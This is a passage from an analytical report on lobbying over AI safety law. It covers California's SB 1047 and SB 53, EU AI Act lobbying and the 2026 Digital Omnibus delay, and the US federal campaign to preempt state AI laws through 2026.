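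Newsom's position also resembled that of the short-sighted official in the worked example. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and his last term was due to end in January 2027, probably before most of the harms the bill addressed could occur. Any governor near the end of a term would have the same incentive, though, so this doesn't show what motivated Newsom. No public document shows that he vetoed the bill because of pressure or donations.

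The influence on the bill's text is much easier to establish. Calvin linked several of the August amendments to feedback from industry and other groups, and Brookings concluded that misrepresentation probably helped remove the "reasonable assurance" standard. A false claim can therefore change a bill even after the bill's author has refuted it, because amending the bill is often the easiest way to end the argument.

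### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts to help develop an alternative. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, World Labs. The group's final report, in June 2025, nonetheless recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and it supported outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It also warned against relying on computing power alone to decide which models to regulate.

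Wiener turned much of this into a new bill, SB 53. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0 before the committee hearing covered in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The table compares its main provisions with those of the bill he had vetoed.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
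| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
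| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees generally | Mainly protects staff who work on serious safety risks |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in most respects, and a fine of $1 million means little to a company with $500 million in revenue. It is stronger in one way: the attorney general can act when a company breaks its own published safety plan, before anyone is hurt. The August amendments had removed that power from SB 1047.

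The developers' positions also changed. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047 even after the amendments, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's rules, and it later welcomed the signed law as a step toward matching federal policy. Meta also called the law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations remained critical, and some opponents were by then asking Congress to override state AI laws.

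SB 53 mostly required large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety policy that several of them already had. It omitted more demanding requirements, such as audits and a general duty of care. The companies could support it without taking on much new, so their support does not prove that they had objected only to the details of SB 1047.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized the company. One was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which had sponsored SB 1047 and also supported SB 53. Nathan Calvin, who had explained the amendments to SB 1047 a year earlier, was now Encode's general counsel. He said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August to serve him with a subpoena. It demanded, among other things, his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former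 OpenAI employees.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Kwon described subpoenas as a normal part of such a case and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had asked for it to match other standards. Encode denied receiving funding from Musk.

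Asking about Musk's money was reasonable, since hidden funding matters whichever side it supports. The request for messages about SB 53 is harder to justify, because the bill had nothing to do with OpenAI's structure. At best, OpenAI's lawyers asked for far more than they needed, as lawyers often do. Even so, a small nonprofit must spend money and staff time answering a broad subpoena, and legislators or former employees may hesitate to talk to a group that might have to hand over their messages.

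Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great. There is no evidence that OpenAI sent them to stop SB 53, which became law. But demanding records of private discussions about pending legislation comes closer to obstruction than anything in Andreessen Horowitz's letter, which at least addressed the bill in public.

### Auditing and the line between obstruction and compromise

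California's auditing laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, brought back the audits that SB 53 had left out, this time with industry backing. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers that chose to apply, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposal to register AI auditors and set standards for their conduct.

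A company has good reasons to prefer a voluntary audit that helps it in court over the mandatory yearly audit in SB 1047. Voluntary audits can still be useful, because even a company that volunteers could fail one. Their value depends on who chooses and pays the auditor and on whether the auditor can report bad results to the state. An auditor without that independence could end up in the same position as Boeing's authorized representatives.

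The weaker law that followed the veto of SB 1047 was an ordinary compromise. The governor asked for expert advice and signed a bill that followed much of it, and Wiener wrote both bills. Some of the campaign against SB 1047 was still obstruction, because opponents made false statements about its requirements when they could have read the text. Andreessen Horowitz's points about fine-tuning and the shutdown clause were legitimate, and the final bill was clearer because of them.

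The veto also left California without binding safety rules for frontier models for another year. SB 1047's main duties would have applied from the start of 2025, whereas SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Some of that year went toward better evidence and a law that more people could accept. No one can say how much the false claims contributed to the delay, since Newsom might have vetoed the bill without them.

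## Lobbying over the EU AI Act, from general-purpose models to the 2026 delay

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but most of its duties were due to start in stages over the next three years, which gave opponents more chances to weaken it. Companies had already tried to narrow the duties while legislators were writing them. They then tried to soften the guidance on how to comply, and finally to postpone the remaining duties. Several governments helped them. Developers of the most capable models still ended up with binding duties, while the makers of many other AI systems got an extra 12 to 16 months to comply.

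### What the Act regulates

The Act mostly sorts AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. It classes others as high-risk, including screening job applicants, marking exams and controlling a machine's safety functions. Makers of high-risk systems must assess the risks, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Makers of chatbots must ensure that users are told they are talking to a machine. Most other uses face few rules or none.

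A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, fits badly into this scheme because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. Legislators could put the duties on the company that builds the model, or on the companies that turn it into products. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, hadn't settled this when it proposed the Act in 2021.

### OpenAI's white paper

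By 2022, legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.

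Some of OpenAI's requests were sensible. It wanted developers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment, and AI that only drafts job descriptions to stay out of the high-risk class. Its weakest argument was a long account of its own safeguards, which it seemed to offer as a reason for lighter treatment. Those safeguards were voluntary, so OpenAI could have dropped them at any time.

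In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Perrigo counts this as a success for OpenAI, but Microsoft and Google had made much the same case, and nobody can separate the influence of the three companies.

Perrigo also contrasts the white paper with the public calls for AI regulation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in 2023. The contrast is real, but it is less damning because the white paper came about eight months earlier, before the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI says officials had asked for its views. In May 2023 Altman said publicly that the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, then took this back. OpenAI's conduct was ordinary lobbying rather than obstruction, although the public learned of the white paper only through a freedom-of-information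 request.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

Parliament's position created separate duties for developers of "foundation models," its term for large models that others can adapt to many uses. By October 2023, negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the member states were discussing a stricter tier for the most capable models, with regular checks by independent auditors. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes these talks in *Byte by byte* (2023), using the companies' own position papers, which it obtained from governments. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, and Google asked them to reject the top tier. The Biden administration suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

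Opposition from inside Europe nearly defeated these rules. Mistral, a French startup founded in the spring of 2023, had about 18 employees and hoped to compete with OpenAI. One of its founding advisers was Cédric O, a former French minister for the digital economy. He wrote that the rules would effectively ban European language models, and he helped organize an open letter from 150 European companies opposing the rules. He and one of Mistral's founders also sat on a French government committee on AI. Germany had its own aspiring competitor to OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million.

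In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct," according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Companies would choose whether to sign a code, which would then bind them, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) adds that there would be no sanctions at first.

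The three governments wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, as Microsoft and OpenAI had also argued. This argument has some merit, because a developer cannot foresee everything that customers will do with a model. But a hospital that buys an AI product cannot inspect the data behind the model or remove a dangerous ability from it. Some serious misuse, such as using a model to help with a cyberattack, also does not require a product built on the model.

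Their other argument was that Europe would have to rely on American models if its own developers failed. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that the continent's future competitiveness depended on building its own models. This was a long-term concern, so it would be unfair to call the governments' position simply short-sighted. But it was a poor argument against the top tier, whose stricter rules would mostly have burdened Mistral's larger rivals. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate that this tier would have covered roughly ten companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

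No published document shows that Mistral or Aleph Alpha wrote the joint paper. Cédric O's two roles are a clear case of the revolving door, but both governments had their own reasons to want a national AI champion.

### The compromise of December 2023

Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, that kept the binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Some exemptions apply to open-source models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

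France, Germany and Italy therefore lost the main argument, although opponents of strict rules had some success. The Act does not require the regular outside audits that negotiators had discussed in October. It lets developers show that they comply by following a code of practice, and it gave the Commission no power to fine them until a year after their duties began. Corporate Europe Observatory was too pessimistic when it wrote, shortly before the deal, that the big technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing rules for these models.

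### Meetings and money

The same group counted the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, up to about October. Of 97 meetings, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) reported 277 meetings on AI, of which 185, or two-thirds, were with industry, up from 56% from 2019 to 2022. The busiest month was March 2023, when Parliament's lead negotiators proposed putting systems like ChatGPT in the high-risk class.

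Technology companies and their associations also increased their declared spending on lobbying EU institutions, from about €97 million a year in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl calculated the 2025 figure, which is reported in Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). They also estimated that the sector had 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The groups' later figure of €73 million, in LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026), covers only the biggest spenders, so it does not show that total spending fell.

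The figures are probably sound, even though both groups want tighter limits on lobbying, because companies declared the budgets themselves and officials reported the meetings. They are weaker evidence of influence, since the spending covers every digital law, including those on privacy and online platforms, and inflation explains part of the rise. Still, a Commission official who hears from industry seven times for every meeting with a civil society group will know the industry's problems much better than anyone else's. Wei and colleagues would call this information capture if it led to a policy against the public interest.

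### The code of practice

The code of practice turns the Act's broad duties on model developers into specific steps. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft it from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment through meetings and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that technology companies had more access to the drafters than anyone else. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among these companies.

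The Commission could defend giving developers extra time on the grounds that they know which tests are practical and that a voluntary code is useless if nobody signs it, but this defense is weaker for the last weeks of drafting. In an opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access just as the text was becoming final. Campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates misconduct by EU institutions, that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes this allegation, which a complaint alone does not prove.

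Meta called the second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. That draft would have required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, published in March 2025, softened this requirement by moving such discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafting chairs presented the text as a significant advance on the second and invited comments until March 30.

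A group of MEPs objected to the change and urged Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to reject the code if it failed to protect society from systemic risks, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The drafters had a defensible legal reason for the change, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. The final code named only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But it also required companies to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It called for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions, so the industry got less on this point than it had asked for in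 2023.

The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. The final version appeared in July 2025, about two months late and less than a month before the duties it explained took effect.

EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and must convince the Commission in some other way that it complies.

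### The request to stop the clock

On July 3, 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay, or "clock-stop," to both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the general-purpose model duties due within weeks. The Commission replied that this would not happen at that time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

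The companies could cite a September 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States largely because it had so few successful technology companies, and that overlapping rules made it harder for new ones to grow. He criticized the Act's extra duties for models above a computing threshold because some leading models already exceeded it. That seems an odd complaint, since legislators chose the threshold to cover the leading models. A year later Draghi proposed pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

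American pressure also grew in August 2025, when President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies. He did not mention the AI Act by name.

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. The law firm Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* notes that the Commission had firmly denied any plan to delay the Act, and that the reversal followed intense business lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration.

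### What the Omnibus changed

Negotiations broke down in late April 2026 but succeeded on May 7, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
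|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

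Besides moving dates, the law requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, where they previously had to ensure a sufficient level of it. The law also removed most machinery from the Act's direct scope, a change that AI Law Wiki attributes to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. But the Commission must write similar requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

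Other changes were stricter. From December 2, 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. These changes suggest that freeing companies from oversight was not the law's only purpose.

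### Whether delay was the goal

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards explaining how to meet the Act's requirements were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce them. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies. Without one, it has to interpret the law itself and may have to redo the work later. The new law states that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

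This is a good reason for some delay. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty, but a firm with ten employees may drop the product. Applying a law before anyone is ready to enforce it would also do little for safety.

However, the small-firm argument doesn't justify delaying the rules for everyone. Legislators could have given small firms more time while holding Microsoft and Google to the original date. Missing standards are a stronger reason for delay because they affect companies of every size. The Commission's proposal would have started the duties soon after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with the dates in the table as final deadlines. Legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready early. In return, companies know when to be ready, and late standards cannot automatically cause another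 delay.

Industry also helps write the standards. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that big technology companies could afford to staff the committees while most nonprofits could not. This imbalance may affect what the standards require, but it is not evidence that anyone deliberately delayed them.

Campaigners say the package closely matched the industry's requests. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) summarizes an analysis of eight changes to EU digital laws, seven of which closely followed the positions of large technology companies. But the campaigners chose the eight changes, which also covered privacy law, and officials may have good reasons to agree with a company. The group's complaint that the Commission skipped impact assessments is harder to rebut, because an assessment might have tested the claims about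 cost.

The best evidence that a technology company has sought delay for its own sake concerns proposed EU rules on online privacy. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) quotes a court document in which Google said it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" them. The Commission withdrew the rules in 2025, eight years after proposing them. No comparable admission about the AI Act is public.

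A company can gain a lot from delaying a rule, even if the rule eventually takes effect. In the worked example, once accidents become possible, the industry gains 10 units and society loses an expected 20 for each year without the rule. Over sixteen months, the industry would gain about 13 and society would lose about 27. Companies can also ask for a delay more easily than for repeal, because they can still say they support the rule.

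Some effects of the delay will outlast the new deadlines. The high-risk duties generally don't apply to a design that was on sale before the deadline unless the maker changes it significantly. The Omnibus confirmed that selling one unit in time is enough to exempt later copies of the same design. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk rules. Because the delay came late, it also rewarded companies that had put off preparing and gave no advantage to those that had paid to be ready by August 2026.

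Postponing the high-risk duties until standards exist is defensible, so the delay alone is not obstruction. Asking to postpone the duties on general-purpose models was harder to justify, because a code of practice that the developers had helped to shape was nearly finished.

### The powers that began on August 2, 2026

The Commission still refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models. Developers' duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the power to enforce them began a year later, as planned. The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

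The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The AI Office still needs people who can judge whether a developer's tests are any good, and the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that such people are hard to hire and keep. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent technical staff, but it does not set a budget or staffing figure.

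## The campaign to override US state AI laws, 2025–2026

Unlike the European Union, which postponed duties that were already law, the United States had no federal AI safety law to postpone, so opponents of regulation targeted the laws that states had begun to pass. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration, Republicans in Congress and much of the technology industry tried to override those laws through legislation, lawsuits, agency statements and threats to withhold money. By early December 2026 they had won neither a federal statute nor a court ruling that a state AI law was invalid. But Colorado had repealed its broad AI law before it took effect, and a Utah safety bill had died after the White House objected.

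### What preemption does

Under the US doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Overriding state laws when Congress has set no national rule leaves an industry with almost no specific rules, as happened with derivatives in 2000.

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within three days. A moratorium would stop the state from enforcing that deadline for some number of years, without replacing it. Full preemption would replace it with a federal deadline of, for example, 15 days, which no state could shorten. Under floor preemption, the 15-day deadline would apply everywhere, but the state could keep its stricter one.

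Politicians have described very different proposals as a "national standard," so the phrase alone doesn't reveal which of these a bill would do.

### Two failures in Congress

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. States that enforced AI regulations would have lost federal funding, as Butler (2025) explains in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption. The House passed a version, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium.

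There is a case for a pause, since early laws on a new technology can age badly, as Dickinson argues, and Congress might write a better one if it had time. But the moratorium would have overridden every state law specific to AI and put "essentially nothing" in their place, as Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something*. It would also have weakened the pressure on Congress to act. Companies that face fifty state legislatures have a reason to want a federal law, and the prospect of a decade without AI rules would have removed much of that reason.

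Cruz said in September 2025 that his idea was "not at all dead." In November, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026), and Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill then failed too (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

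Both attempts relied on large bills that Congress was under pressure to pass for other reasons. This tactic is common and legal, but it makes a single provision harder for legislators to reject and easier to miss, as some missed the delegation rules in the 2018 aviation law. Here they noticed the moratorium, and the 99–1 vote suggests that few senators wanted to defend it once they had to vote on it separately.

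### Executive Order 14365

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11. Its three objections to state laws are that they create a patchwork of 50 regimes, that they increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some of them regulate business in other states.

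A president can't repeal a state law, so the order pressured states in other ways. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to any money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband program that wasn't needed to build networks. Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.

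The order also lists areas that states could continue to regulate, including child safety and their own use of AI. But these exceptions apply only to the legislation that the White House would recommend to Congress, not to the task force or the funding condition.

A funding condition can work even if no court finds a state law invalid, because a state that needs the money may give up a law it would have successfully defended. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

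In Utah the White House applied pressure more directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

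The timing suggests that the letter helped kill the bill, though bills die for many reasons. The letter was also less constructive than the industry's campaign against California's SB 1047, because it called Fiefia's bill "unfixable", while some of the industry's objections led to amendments. Republican voters in Fiefia's district don't seem to have minded the bill, since he beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

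### The March framework and the trade commission

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that the framework supported some protections for children, for consumers facing scams and higher energy costs, and for people whose voice or likeness is copied with AI. It would let states keep enforcing general laws and deciding where data centers go. But it opposed any new federal body to write AI rules, relying instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards.

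The framework therefore offered more than the moratorium had, though EPIC called it light on protection. Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, was by then promoting a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and creators. Her change of position suggests she had objected to getting nothing in return for preemption, rather than to preemption itself.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, tried a different legal theory. The executive order had told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a state that requires a company to alter a truthful answer is requiring it to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement along these lines. Under the proposal,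 a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicted with federal regulation, according to *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The theory also fits some AI systems poorly. If someone asks a chatbot for the date of an event, a law could distort the correct answer. But a program that scores job applicants makes predictions, and reducing an unfair pattern in its scores may make those predictions more or less accurate. It isn't obvious that changing the scores deceives anyone.

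### Colorado's law

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," which included worse outcomes, even unintentional ones, for people of a particular race or sex. Companies would have needed risk management programs and annual impact assessments, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026).

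The law faced resistance well before the executive order. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, publicly invited changes when he signed it, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that many technology companies said its costs would drive businesses away from Colorado. Polis also supported the ten-year moratorium in Congress, although his attorney general and about 40 others opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

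Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law unconstitutionally forced developers to build the state's preferred views into their products. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection both by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

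Three days later a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the Colorado AI Act. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, though McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the suspension as a court blocking the law. LexBlog reports that Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the suspension because legislators were already planning a rewrite. The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the state house by 57 votes to 6 and the senate by 34 to 1, according to LawFuel. Polis signed it on May 14.

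Colorado's new law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also omits the earlier bias audit requirement and the diversity exemption that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). EPIC objects that many industries likely to use these tools are exempt.

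Colorado would probably have weakened its AI law even without pressure from the Trump administration. A bipartisan state committee recommended the changes, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists federal pressure as only one of the concerns that led to them. The lawsuit more likely affected the timing than the outcome, though it may have discouraged legislators from keeping the parts that the Justice Department had attacked.

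Colorado also repealed the law before a court could rule on the legal arguments against it. Another state considering a similar duty now faces the same threat of a lawsuit, with no ruling to indicate whether it would win. That uncertainty may be enough to make a small state legislature drop the idea.

### A federal bill with something in return

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state laws for three years but also placed federal duties on AI companies. Trahan wrote that the powerful hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

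Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Licensed auditors would have checked them twice a year. Violations could have cost up to $1 million per day.

In exchange, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the bill turned the existing floor into a ceiling. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports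 that two industry associations supported the draft, while the union federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups criticized its preemption.

Bullock, who researches the law of AI safety, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but concluded that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. He worried that courts would probably look at what a state law does rather than what it claims to regulate. In one case he cites, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state law on how chatbots treat children might be invalid if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

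Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have overridden even Colorado's weakened replacement, along with parts of a Texas law against AI built to produce child sexual abuse material. He worried more about laws that states had not yet written, because the most serious dangers might become obvious in 2027 or 2028, while states were still unable to act. Fiefia made the same point, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

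### The FRONTIER Act and the change to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan then split their package into separate bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the bill's preemption was much narrower. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws.

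This comes close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress removes a state rule only where it sets a federal rule on the same subject. The federal rules would also have been stronger than California's SB 53 in several ways. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The very largest would also need a licensed outside body, with access to their records at any time, to assess whether their safety measures were adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, far above SB 53's limit.

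A supporter of strong safety rules could reasonably accept that trade, though it has two weaknesses. The first is that the Commerce Department would be in charge of enforcement, and Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. A strict law does little if the department doesn't enforce it. The bill partly addresses this by also letting state attorneys general enforce some of the duties. The second weakness is that states could not respond if the federal rules proved inadequate, and Congress is slow to amend its laws.

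On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that changed the preemption to a floor, so the bill would override only state laws with weaker protections than its own. By then, Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, so Trahan had less need for Republican votes in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

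A floor gives the industry less of what it wants, because a company that operates nationwide must still track every stricter state law. A floor may also be hard to apply. If a state requires faster incident reports but no audits, a court would have to decide whether to judge "more protective" by the state law as a whole or by comparing it with the federal one rule by rule. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is unclear how the bill would handle this.

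### A voluntary accord and a divided industry

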